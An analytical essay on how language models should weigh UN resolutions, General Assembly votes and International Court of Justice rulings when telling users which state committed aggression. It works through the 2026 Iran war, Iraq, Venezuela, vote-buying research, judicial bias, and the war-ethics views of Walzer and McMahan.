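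On 11 March the UN Security Council voted on two drafts. Bahrain's passed by 13 votes to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, and became *Resolution 2817 (2026)*. The resolution condemned "the egregious attacks" by Iran on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, determined that they were "a breach of international law", and affirmed the right of self-defence against them. It does not call the attacks aggression, and it mentions neither the United States nor Israel. It had 135 co-sponsors, about 70 percent of the UN's members, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States*.

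Russia's draft called on "all parties" to stop fighting but named none of them. It got four votes in favor and two against, with nine abstentions (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). It was five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. Latvia agreed with the contents but voted against the draft because Russia was violating the same principles in Ukraine. Even if the draft had passed, it would not have been a finding that the United States and Israel had broken the law.

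The only veto on the war in Gaston's list, which runs to September 2026, protected Iran. On 7 April China and Russia blocked a draft that demanded an end to Iranian attacks on merchant ships and to any obstruction of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Eleven members voted for it. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the sponsors had repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain. According to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2026), China's ambassador said the draft failed to capture the root causes of the conflict, and Iran's called it an attempt to "punish the victim".

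This veto brought the Strait of Hormuz before the Assembly on 16 April. Its president, Annalena Baerbock, urged governments to propose resolutions on the strait and on the whole region, but none followed. Gaston suggests the Assembly, like the Council, may have missed an opportunity. The United States never had to veto a draft about the attack of 28 February, so the attack itself did not trigger an Assembly debate.

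On 12 March, a group of independent human rights experts appointed by the UN called the attack on Iran illegal and "an act of aggression". Sri Lanka Brief's *UN experts denounce aggression on Iran and Lebanon* reproduces their statement. Common Dreams (2026) noted its sharp contrast with the resolution the Council had just adopted. But such experts are unpaid, are not UN staff and serve in an individual capacity, according to a standard note on ReliefWeb. Their statement is not a formal finding, so a chatbot would be wrong to summarize it as "the UN has called the attack aggression".

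In April over 100 international lawyers based in the United States published a letter, *Over 100 international law experts warn* (Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), calling the attack a clear violation of the Charter. They argued that the Council had not authorised the attack, Iran had not attacked either country, and there was no evidence that it was about to.

### The case that the attack was lawful

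In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, Ambassador Mike Waltz told the Council that his country was defending itself and Israel in "the latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, made a longer argument in a memorandum of 21 April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He listed well over 100 attacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and their partners on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, as well as Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in April and October 2024.

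Rubinstein argued that the conflict these attacks started had never ended. In his view, the United States therefore did not need to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent or reconsider whether force was necessary and proportionate, though he thought it was both. Israel has also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. *Legal Position* (2026), a paper by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, instead defends the attack as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

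Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* replies that Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. The Geneva Conventions protect people whenever states are in an armed conflict, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to start one. But an existing conflict does not give either state a right to launch a major attack. Otherwise Russia could defend its 2022 invasion by pointing out that it had been fighting Ukraine since 2014.

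The facts also pose problems for Rubinstein. President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June 2025 war, and the memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after it. Just Security adds that both of Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, including a deadly strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, whom D'Alessandra quotes, think the ceasefire and the damage to Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 made a new attack on Iran harder to justify. D'Alessandra concludes that the attack was unlawful, although she allows that evidence of an imminent Iranian attack could still emerge.

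A state under repeated attack does not have to wait for each new missile before it responds, so Rubinstein's argument would have been much stronger during the exchanges of 2024 than it is eight months after a ceasefire.

### What a model would tell its users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who is to blame for this war. Under binding deference, it would have to say something like, "Iran broke international law by attacking seven neighbouring states, as the Security Council determined. I can't say whether the United States and Israel broke it by attacking Iran, because no UN body or court has ruled on that." Both sentences would be accurate, but many people would conclude that Iran was the main wrongdoer, and some might not realise that it was responding to an attack.

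The lack of a finding on the attack of 28 February also makes the Council's finding against Iran harder to interpret. If that attack was unlawful, Iran had a right to defend itself. That right might have covered a strike on an American base in a Gulf state if US forces were using the base to attack Iran. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states without addressing whether it did. Its finding is most secure for the deliberate strikes on homes and other civilian targets, which self-defence cannot justify.

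A model that presumed findings to be correct could accept the Council's resolution and also apply the Charter to the attack that came before it. It might answer, "The United States and Israel attacked first. Their attack was probably illegal, because the Council had not authorised force and there is no public evidence that Iran was about to attack. They say they acted in self-defence, and no UN body has ruled on that claim. Iran also broke the law when it struck civilian targets in neighbouring countries."

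The model could support this answer with an earlier finding. When the Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States voted in favour and said that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another was not a sufficient reason to use force against it. The cases differ, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, but the American position of 1981 counts against an attack justified mainly by what Iran might do later.

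### Iraq and Venezuela

No UN body or court has ruled on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a draft Security Council resolution that would have cleared the way for war, because France had threatened to veto it and they lacked the nine votes needed to pass it. The United States and Britain then invaded, arguing that the Council's resolutions from the 1990–91 Gulf crisis still authorised force. Two months later the Council recognised them as occupying powers without saying whether the invasion had been legal, and the General Assembly did not vote on the question.

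Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called the 2003 invasion of Iraq illegal in 2004, and an inquiry set up by the Dutch government concluded in 2010 that it had no adequate basis in international law. Neither statement is a formal finding. More than twenty years after the invasion, a model under binding deference could say that Iraq breached the peace by invading Kuwait, but it could not give a verdict on the invasion of Iraq.

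In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face trial. Gaston's list includes no veto about the operation, and the Assembly did not take up the operation either.

The Assembly has criticized the United States more strongly in the past. In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama to seize its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who later stood trial in Florida. After the United States, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council draft, the Assembly voted by 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions, to call the invasion "a flagrant violation of international law". The raid on Caracas was much smaller, which may partly explain the difference. But governments also choose when to confront the United States, so their choice in 2026 is poor evidence of whether the raid was legal.

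### How much silence should count

Probability theory gives a way to measure what silence is worth. Suppose a model starts with no view and gives a 0.5 probability that a state's use of force was aggression. Suppose also that an ordinary state draws a finding 60 percent of the time when it commits aggression, and 5 percent of the time when it uses force lawfully. Silence then follows 40 percent of aggressions and 95 percent of lawful uses of force. By Bayes' rule, the probability of aggression after silence is:

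(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A permanent member can block the Council and put pressure on other governments in the Assembly. If it draws a finding for only 10 percent of its aggressions and 2 percent of its lawful uses of force, silence hardly changes the probability:

| Who used force | Finding if aggression | Finding if lawful | Probability of aggression after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
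| Ordinary state | 60% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Ordinary state in a neglected war | 20% | 2% | 0.45 |
| Permanent member | 10% | 2% | 0.48 |

All these numbers are invented, and 60 percent is probably too high for most ordinary states because UN bodies have rarely called anything aggression. The row for a neglected war may be more accurate for fighting like that between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

How much a model should infer from silence therefore depends on who is accused. If Veldia openly invaded Tormark and the Assembly debated the invasion for a year without condemning it, there would be some reason to think Veldia's claim of self-defence might be better than it looked. The same silence about the United States or Russia would be almost no evidence. Allies of permanent members are somewhere in between. The Council condemned Israeli attacks in 1981 and 1985, but the United States has often used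 its veto on Israel's behalf. Silence a week after an attack is also weak evidence, whoever the attacker is, because most bodies have not yet had a chance to act.

A model will rarely start from a probability of 0.5, since it usually has information about who attacked and what reasons they gave. Suppose that information has raised the probability to 0.85. The lack of a ruling would lower it to about 0.70 for the ordinary state in the first row, but only to about 0.84 for a permanent member. In the case of Iran, the model's answer should depend almost entirely on the facts and the legal arguments.

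### Does selective enforcement discredit the findings?

The UN experts warned that the attack on Iran threatened to set a precedent of "total impunity for some of the world's strongest military powers". If UN bodies condemn weak states and spare strong ones, a model that repeats their findings will treat states just as unevenly in millions of conversations.

Defenders of the findings can reply that sparing one offender does not make another innocent. The Nuremberg judges never tried Soviet leaders for invading Poland, but Germany's invasion of Poland was still aggression. Latvia's vote against the Russian draft shows why it helps to judge a proposal separately from its sponsor. Russia was a hypocritical sponsor, but that did not make its demand that everyone stop fighting any worse.

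The war with Iran gives this reply some support. The UN experts thought the Council had failed in its duty, yet they agreed that Iran's strikes on residential towers and desalination plants in the Gulf were illegal. The letter by Dannenbaum and colleagues mainly criticises the United States, but it also refers to Iran's "ongoing unlawful strikes on civilian infrastructure". People who believe the Council ignored the more serious violation still accept most of what it found about Iran.

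But the reply works only if selectivity means just that some guilty states escape findings. With the invented figures for an ordinary state, a finding raises the probability of aggression from 0.5 to 0.92, however many permanent members escape. That probability falls if hostility to a state also produces findings against its lawful uses of force. If an unpopular state draws a finding for 80 percent of its aggressions and 40 percent of its lawful uses of force, a finding raises the probability only to 0.67.

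Accurate findings can also produce a worthless ranking. Suppose a student asks which countries have committed the most aggression since 1945, and the model ranks them by how often UN bodies have used the word. South Africa and Israel would rank well above the United States, which would have no entries despite its invasions of Grenada, Panama and Iraq.

These problems rule out binding deference but not a presumption in favour of findings, which lets the model judge for itself when there is no finding. Whichever approach a developer chooses, the model should explain why a finding is missing. Telling a user only that "no UN body has ruled on the attack" makes the question sound more open than it is. The user also needs to know that the United States can veto any finding the Security Council might make against it.

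## How political are the votes and the rulings?

Governments vote at the UN partly out of friendship, fear and self-interest, so the size of a majority does not reliably show whether a finding is correct. Judges at the International Court of Justice are also biased, mostly towards their own countries, but one or two biased judges rarely change the result on a bench of fifteen. This is another reason for language models to give the Court's rulings more weight than General Assembly votes. When a model's answer relies on a vote, it should take into account which governments supported the text as well as how many.

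### Aid and votes

Developing countries tend to receive more aid while they hold a temporary seat on the Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid these countries received during their two-year terms with the aid they received at other times, using American aid figures from 1946 to 2001. On average, a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 percent when it joined the Council, and its aid from the UN by 8 percent. Most of the UN increase seems to have come through UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence.

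Kuziemko and Werker think the timing of the extra aid counts against two explanations other than bribery. One is that a seat draws attention to a country's needs, and the other is that a country wins a seat because its standing in the world is already rising. Aid rose sharply in the year of the election and fell back almost as soon as the term ended, when the country was presumably no less needy. Aid also rose more when the Council was busy, by 166 percent according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. Countries can't choose which crises happen during their terms, so the most likely reason is that their votes had become more valuable.

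Aid figures alone can't show that anyone changed a vote, but voting records also suggest that aid influences votes. Between 1946 and 2015, Council members allied with the United States received more American aid when they voted with it. Less friendly members that voted with the United States received loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and members that voted against it received neither the aid nor the loans. Yemen lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf crisis.

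A temporary member's vote may be worth paying for because a single vote can decide a close resolution, as with the 1976 resolution on Angola. On average, though, temporary members have little power. Kuziemko and Werker mention a calculation, averaged over every possible line-up of votes, that gives each temporary member less than 0.2 percent of the Council's voting power, compared with 19.6 percent for each permanent member.

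Early research on aid and voting in the General Assembly had mixed results and seldom established whether aid influenced votes or votes influenced aid. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) tried to improve on it in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* by separating different kinds of aid to 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. They concluded that American aid did buy votes, mainly through grants and general budget support, which governments can spend largely as they like. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors, which is some evidence against the explanation that rich countries simply give more to governments that agree with them.

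Money also seems to affect who gets onto the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win a seat.

Governments vote in fairly stable groups in the Assembly, so much of their voting can be explained without payments. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses the votes since 1946 to place every country on a single line for each year, running broadly from supporters to opponents of the international order led by the United States. The Assembly votes on many of the same texts year after year, which made it possible to distinguish a change in a country's position from a change in the topics put to a vote.

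If a government's position on nuclear weapons and Palestine helps to predict its vote on a war elsewhere, its vote on that war is only partly a judgment of the evidence, though countries close together on the line may sincerely agree. None of this research looks at findings of aggression separately, because they are too rare for that kind of statistics.

### Why Cuba lost 35 votes

Cuba's annual resolution against the American embargo is a useful test because the main demand stays the same. It does not concern armed force, so it is not a formal finding on aggression. UN News' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) and Gomez (2026), in *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN*, give most of the figures below:

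| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2016 | 191 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the resolution lost 35 supporters. Opponents rose by 10 and abstentions by 13, and 12 more states did not vote.

The embargo had become harsher over the same period. On 29 January 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing tariffs on countries that supply Cuba with oil, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Assembly Renews Call to End Cuba Embargo as Support Falls* (2026). If governments had voted only on how the United States was treating Cuba, support for the resolution should have grown.

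American lobbying is the most obvious explanation for the first-time abstentions and votes against the UN resolution condemning the US embargo of Cuba. Slodkowski's *US gets more countries to oppose UN resolution condemning its Cuba embargo* (2026) and the Associated Press report *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out*, published by KSL, both attribute them to a campaign by Washington. Two weeks before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio phoned El Salvador's president and urged him to help advance "shared priorities at the United Nations", according to Xinhua's *Cuba slams U.S. for pressing countries to vote against lifting embargo* (2026).

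Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, went further and accused the United States of threatening other countries with sanctions, punitive tariffs and visa refusals (Xinhua, *Cuban FM slams U.S. strong-arm diplomacy ahead of key UN vote*, 2026). He is not a neutral source, and he named no government that had received such a threat. But the tariff order was public, so any government that sold oil to Cuba could read it.

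Some governments gave other reasons. Italy, which had supported the resolution since 1995, abstained this time. *Italy Explains Historic Abstention in UN Vote on Cuba Embargo* (Salinas, 2026) quotes the Italian foreign ministry on Cuba's lack of reforms, its political prisoners and its position on Russia's war. Cuba had voted against the Assembly's resolution on Ukraine that February, and Ukraine had voted against Cuba's resolution in 2025.

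The text had also changed. According to Rodríguez, it was the first to address the American fuel blockade and the "collective punishment" of Cubans, so a government that supported the old wording could have disliked the changes. Support had slipped before Rubio's call. Gomez reports that a procedural proposal in July to hold an extra debate about the embargo got only 136 votes.

Lobbying probably explains a good part of the fall in the majority, but nobody has measured how much. For a model, the amount may not matter much. Italy still said that the embargo harmed Cubans and that lifting it might help open up the economy. It withheld its vote because it disapproved of the Cuban government, which is also a political reason and has no bearing on whether the embargo is lawful. A model that based its confidence on the size of the majority would have become less confident in the case against the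 embargo in the year the United States tightened it.

### Headlines about tallies

Governments and news agencies also choose how to present a vote. *U.S. embargo on Cuba draws overwhelming UN condemnation for 34th straight year* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, did not lead with the lost votes. UN News led with the fact that support was the weakest in two decades. Both descriptions are defensible, since 130 votes is a large majority and a large drop in support. Gomez called it Cuba's worst result since the proposal was first introduced in 1992, which is wrong, because only 59 states voted in favour that year.

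The Russian state news agency, RIA Novosti, treated signatures as votes in *Только 51 из 193 стран поддержали антироссийское заявление по Украине в ООН* (2026), published on 23 September 2026. The headline means "Only 51 of 193 countries supported an anti-Russian statement on Ukraine at the UN". There had been no vote; France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had told reporters that 51 countries had signed a joint statement, 11 more than the year before.

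A joint statement lists only the states that agree with it, while a vote also records opposition. This statement listed 51 states and did not record the views of the other 142. In February the Assembly had voted on a Ukraine resolution, with 107 states in favour and 12 against. Someone who asks a chatbot how much support Ukraine has at the UN could get either figure, and "51 of 193" sounds like a defeat. A model should check that a tally comes from a vote before repeating it, and give the votes against as well as those in favour.

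### The charge of bias against Israel

UN Watch, a Geneva group that monitors the UN and severely criticizes its treatment of Israel, counts 187 General Assembly resolutions on Israel between 2015 and 2025, about two-thirds of the total, and 90 on all other countries combined. The group argues that no consistent standard could produce those numbers while some of the world's most repressive governments face no resolutions. In its view, those governments have enough allies to protect them, Israel does not, and the resolutions are meant to make the Jewish state a pariah.

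The complaint has also come from inside the UN. In 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that political manoeuvring had created a "disproportionate volume of resolutions, reports and conferences criticizing Israel". In 1975 the General Assembly determined, by 72 votes to 35 with 32 abstentions, that Zionism was a form of racism, and in 1991 it revoked that resolution by 111 votes to 25. A model required to defer to the Assembly on such questions would have had to call Zionism a form of racism until the 1991 vote and then stop.

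Defenders of the Assembly make three main replies. First, many of the resolutions are annual, so a count over eleven years includes much the same text eleven times. Second, Israel's occupation has lasted since 1967, and the Palestinian question has been before the UN for even longer. Gulf Times' *UNGA adopts resolution on peaceful settlement of Palestine by overwhelming majority* (2026) reports that Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian representative, made this last point on 1 December 2026 during the debate on one of the annual texts, which passed 151 to 8 with 17 abstentions. Third, American vetoes keep the Security Council from acting, so governments take the matter to the Assembly.

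These replies explain much of the number, but not all of it. Other occupations have also been long, and Russia has used its veto to protect other governments, which has not led to anything like 187 resolutions. The Assembly seems to give Israel more attention than it would give most other states for the same conduct.

Unequal attention, like the neglect of some wars by UN bodies, does not make a resolution false unless hostility also leads governments to condemn lawful conduct. A count of resolutions can't show whether it does. Many of the 187 concern settlements, refugees or peace talks and make no finding about a particular attack. When a resolution does make such a finding, a model would do better to check whether states friendly to Israel agreed. The United States voted to condemn Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor in 1981, so that condemnation is hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile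 majority.

### How much are 141 votes worth?

Statistics offers a rough way to discount votes that move together. If n votes all have the same correlation r with each other, they carry as much information as m independent ones, where:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far chance errors are likely to move the average. If a single vote has variance s², the average of m independent votes has variance s²/m. The average of n votes with correlation r between each pair has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

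In March 2022, 141 states deplored Russia's aggression against Ukraine. With r = 0.2, those votes are worth 141 ÷ (1 + 140 × 0.2) = 141 ÷ 29, or about five independent ones. The 93 votes for Ukraine's text in 2025 are worth almost the same:

| Correlation between votes | Worth of 141 votes | Worth of 93 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

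However many states vote, their votes together cannot be worth more than 1/r, which is five when r is 0.2, so another fifty votes add very little to a majority that is already large.

Five independent votes are still useful evidence. If five observers each have a 60 percent chance of being right, whether or not an invasion is aggression, and all five call it aggression, a model that started with a 0.5 probability of aggression should raise it to about 0.88.

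The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real figure is hard to estimate. r should measure how far governments make the same mistakes, not how often they vote the same way. If thirty delegates all say that Russian troops crossed the border, they agree because it happened, and counting their agreement as bloc voting would make r too high. The correlation also varies a great deal between pairs of states. Once Russia's vote is known, Belarus's adds little evidence, though Kenya's may add quite a lot to Norway's.

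That is why a vote against a state's own ally is so informative. Suppose an ally of the accused would vote to condemn it 30 percent of the time if it was guilty and 3 percent if it was innocent, while a rival would do so 95 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. If the probability of guilt starts at 0.5, the ally's vote to condemn raises it to 0.91, and the rival's raises it only to 0.54. These numbers are invented too, but the ally's vote would be stronger evidence under any plausible numbers.

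Serbia, which has close ties to Russia and refused to join Western sanctions, voted for the March 2022 resolution. Its vote is better evidence than Poland's, although Serbia was also under pressure from the European Union, which it hopes to join. An abstention can also be informative. When the Security Council condemned Israel's raid near Tunis in 1985, the United States could have vetoed the text but abstained. A model that has room for one detail about a vote should probably mention a supporter with close ties to the accused state.

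### Do judges vote for their own countries?

The way judges are chosen for the International Court of Justice gives an obvious reason to suspect bias. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect them for nine-year terms, and a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint a judge for its case.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo examined judges' votes in disputes between states since the Court began work in 1946, to test whether judges favoured their own states and similar ones. Judges voted for their own countries about 90 percent of the time. When their countries were not involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems and cultures. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no evidence that military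 alliances influenced votes, which would be the most worrying bias in a case about a war.

The 90 percent figure overstates the danger. A state that picks a judge for its own case will choose someone who already shares its view of the law, so the judge may vote sincerely. If each side has its own judge, the two votes tend to cancel out, and the other judges decide the case. In Congo v. Uganda, only the judge Uganda had appointed voted against the ruling that Uganda had used force unlawfully.

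More reassuringly, Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) examined dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments, but judges differed more over how far a court should defer to states. These findings may not apply to the Court in The Hague, where the parties are often enemies and the stakes are higher.

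Nationality does not explain every judge's vote. In January 2024 Julia Sebutinde, a Ugandan judge, voted against all six interim orders in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, arguing that the dispute was essentially political. Uganda's ambassador to the UN said that her position did not represent his government's. Aharon Barak, the judge appointed by Israel, voted for two of the six orders, on humanitarian aid and on incitement to genocide. As with votes in the Assembly, his support for those two carries more weight than any other judge's.

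Six months later, in an advisory opinion, the Court found by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. Only Sebutinde thought the Court should not have answered. JUSTICE (2025), a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, summarises her reasons: the questions assumed disputed conclusions, lacked a balanced account of the history and bypassed negotiations. The association had made similar objections in its submission to the Court.

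Her complaint about the questions has some merit. The General Assembly wrote them, and its request referred to Israel's "ongoing violations" and "annexation" as if the Court had already established both. A political body can influence a ruling by how it words the questions. But the judges could have rewritten them, and all except Sebutinde saw no compelling reason to refuse to answer. The American judge, Sarah Cleveland, joined the majority even though Israel is a US ally.

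JUSTICE also points out that the Court's president at the time, Nawaf Salam of Lebanon, wrote separately that Israel's policies were "tantamount to apartheid". Critics of the Court have noted that he later became Lebanon's prime minister. His statement and Sebutinde's dissent are each one judge's opinion, so a model should not present either as a finding of the Court.

By the formula for correlated votes, fifteen judges with r = 0.2 count as about four independent voters, and 141 governments count as only slightly more. The judges have also heard the arguments, so each judge's vote should usually count for more than a government's.

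### Are the rules too open to decide a case?

A more radical criticism is that unbiased judges would not help much, because the law itself can support either side. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi made the best-known version of this argument in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989). He argued that a legal rule must bind states whether they like it or not, because otherwise it would excuse whatever they do. It must also reflect what states do and accept, or it would be only somebody's idea of a better world. Since every legal argument must meet both demands, an opponent can always attack it for failing one of them.

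Veldia's lawyers could say that states regularly strike neighbours who arm rebels, and that a law forbidding this is a fantasy. Tormark's lawyers could answer that if whatever strong states regularly do becomes law, the ban on force means nothing. In Koskenniemi's view, the legal materials alone can't settle the dispute, and choosing between the two arguments is political.

In *Indeterminacy on Trial*, Kohl (2026) applies this line of criticism to the Special Tribunal for Ukraine. He traces the criticism to the 1980s, when writers such as David Kennedy began to treat legal doctrine as rhetorical devices that lawyers use to give rules authority. Kohl argues that the tribunal's founders base it both on Ukraine's jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory and on a claim to deliver international justice.

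Whether the tribunal's legal basis is Ukrainian or international could affect whom it may try. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other countries but may face certain international ones. The tribunal's founders avoided part of the problem by postponing cases against a serving president.

In a 2005 epilogue, Koskenniemi accepted that lawyers can usually predict how an international institution will decide. He attributed this to the institution's settled preferences, which he called structural bias. This makes the criticism harder to dismiss, because a long run of consistent rulings could be evidence of a shared outlook rather than clear rules.

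Some legal positions are still better than others, even though a lawyer can argue for any of them. The rules leave unclear how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first, and how much help to rebels counts as an armed attack. They are much clearer in prohibiting conquest. Even Russia justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as self-defence and the prevention of genocide, rather than claiming that a state may simply invade its neighbour, so the argument was largely about whether the facts supported either excuse.

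The criticism also applies to a model that ignores the Court and works out the law for itself. If fifteen judges can't settle a case from the Charter alone, neither can a chatbot, and its choice would be just as political and much less public. The criticism does justify more caution on the open questions, where a model should lower its confidence and give the main dissenting argument along with the ruling.

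### Would deference make votes worth buying?

Governments would have more reason to trade favours for votes if widely used chatbots repeated those votes as verdicts. A resolution that few people now read would then affect what millions are told when they ask who is to blame for a war. Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest that governments might respond by offering more aid, since temporary Security Council members received the most aid when their votes mattered most.

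Nobody has tested whether chatbots have any such effect, and it may be small, because governments already care a good deal about these votes and changing the outcome in the Assembly is difficult. The Cuba resolution still passed by 130 votes to 17 after a determined American campaign against it. If it had needed a two-thirds majority, its opponents would have had to switch another 33 votes from yes to no to defeat it. The Security Council is an easier target because it has only fifteen members and a text can fail there for lack of one vote.

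The danger from political votes depends on the form of deference. Under binding deference, the model adopts a full verdict if a resolution just reaches two-thirds and none if it just misses, so states have a strong incentive to buy the deciding vote. Under a presumption, the model can treat a narrow majority as weak evidence and ignore it if the facts are against it. If the model only reports the vote, a bought vote changes the tally by one.

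A developer could further reduce the effect of political pressure on its model's answers by having the model discount votes from governments that depend on one of the parties. But someone at the company would have to decide which governments those are, which is itself a political judgment, and one users would find hard to check. And if the model gave special weight to states that voted against their allies, governments would soon learn to try to buy those states' votes.

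## Does a finding of illegality settle who is to blame?

A finding that a state went to war illegally is good evidence that its leaders deserve blame, but it doesn't settle the matter. Some illegal wars may be morally justified. A government that helped cause a war can also share the blame, even though another government broke the law by attacking. So a model that infers blame from a finding of illegality is adding its own moral judgment, which may well be right but which no UN body or court has made.

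### Walzer on what makes aggression wrong

The American philosopher Michael Walzer comes closest to treating a finding of aggression as a moral verdict. He starts from what he calls the legalist paradigm. As McMahan summarises it in *Aggression and Punishment*, the paradigm holds that any use or imminent threat of force against another state's sovereignty or territory is aggression, that aggression is a crime, and that nothing but aggression can justify war.

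Walzer holds that aggression is wrong because it forces people to risk their lives to defend the community they have built together. Veldia's invasion does this to the people of Tormark even if its soldiers don't shoot anyone who stays indoors. On this view, a sound finding that Veldia committed aggression is almost a finding that it did wrong.

But Walzer regarded the paradigm as a baseline and allowed exceptions, such as rescuing people threatened with massacre. He also thought a state may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He defended Israel's first strike against Egypt on 5 June 1967 on these grounds. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer nevertheless thought it unlikely, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, that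 Egypt meant to start the fighting. A court that allowed self-defence only against an actual or imminent attack could therefore have ruled against Israel, and Walzer would still not have blamed Israel for striking first.

Thirty years later, Walzer, in *The Crime of Aggressive War*, complained that international law has one word for too many different acts, as if domestic law had a single name for assault, armed robbery and murder. He proposed a scale from Germany's attack on Poland to wars fought to rescue other people. He placed the 2003 invasion of Iraq nearer the unjust end, because no massacre was under way and the Americans poorly understood the risks they were imposing. Yet he would not call it aggression, since most Iraqis were unwilling to defend Saddam Hussein's regime. He said the same of the American invasion of Panama, which the General Assembly had called a flagrant violation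 of international law.

Walzer asks whether the state under attack protects a common life that its people want to defend. UN bodies do not consider this question, because the Charter gives every member the same legal standing, however badly it treats its citizens.

The trouble with Walzer's question is that the attacker will usually be the first to answer it. In 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which implies that Ukrainians had no separate common life to defend. Their resistance showed that they did, but only after the invasion had begun. A model should be very wary of the claim that a people has no common life of its own when it comes from the government that wants to invade them.

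### McMahan and Rodin on the limits of the law

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the morality of war and the law of war are "utterly different". People design laws to serve certain purposes, but he believes they mostly discover what is right and wrong. In *Laws of War*, he takes most of his examples from the rules on how armies fight, which let soldiers on both sides kill each other. He thinks German soldiers who killed people fighting the Nazis did wrong even if they obeyed every rule. But he would keep the same rules for both sides for now, because most soldiers believe their cause is just, and both sides would claim any extra permission meant for the side in the right.

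McMahan reasons similarly about starting a war. By his definition, a state commits aggression if it attacks another state to stop that state from murdering its own citizens, but it may be right to attack. In such a case, he writes, "aggression is permissible, while defense is wrong". He also accepts that it might be a mistake for the law to allow these attacks, since governments seize on any pretext for war. If he is right, a court can correctly rule against a state that was morally right to fight. A model that blamed the state because of that ruling would be mistaken, even though the ruling was correct.

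Even so, McMahan offers some support for deference. Soldiers find it very hard to tell whether a war is just, so he wants an impartial court to guide them by ruling on wars before or during the fighting. A language model that knows a war only from news reports could use the same guidance. However, McMahan's court would apply a much more detailed law than the current one, which he calls crude. The International Court of Justice has to apply the law as it stands, and most wars never come before it.

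A finding about a state also leaves open which people are to blame. McMahan rejects as "morally grotesque" the idea that a state's guilt passes to all its citizens. *The Morality and Law of War* gives two cases that show the difference between posing a threat and being responsible for it. A politician who sends soldiers to fight an unjustified war might be a legitimate target although he threatens nobody himself. A drugged child soldier forced to fight at gunpoint might not be a legitimate target, even though he does threaten people. A finding that Veldia committed aggression is therefore far from enough to support a model's answer that blames "the Veldians".

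Some philosophers think McMahan's approach goes too far. Lazar (2017) finds its implications for war disturbing and defends conclusions closer to Walzer's, including the view that soldiers who respect the limits on fighting act permissibly whatever their side's aims.

David Rodin questions the other half of the law on force, the right of self-defence. He argues that lawyers and philosophers need to rethink the simple analogy between a person's self-defence and a state's. Suppose Veldia's army would occupy Tormark without killing anyone unless Tormark's army resisted. Tormark could save more lives by surrendering, so its right to fight can't rest on saving lives alone. Rodin also doubts that a state's sovereignty is valuable enough in itself to justify killing for it.

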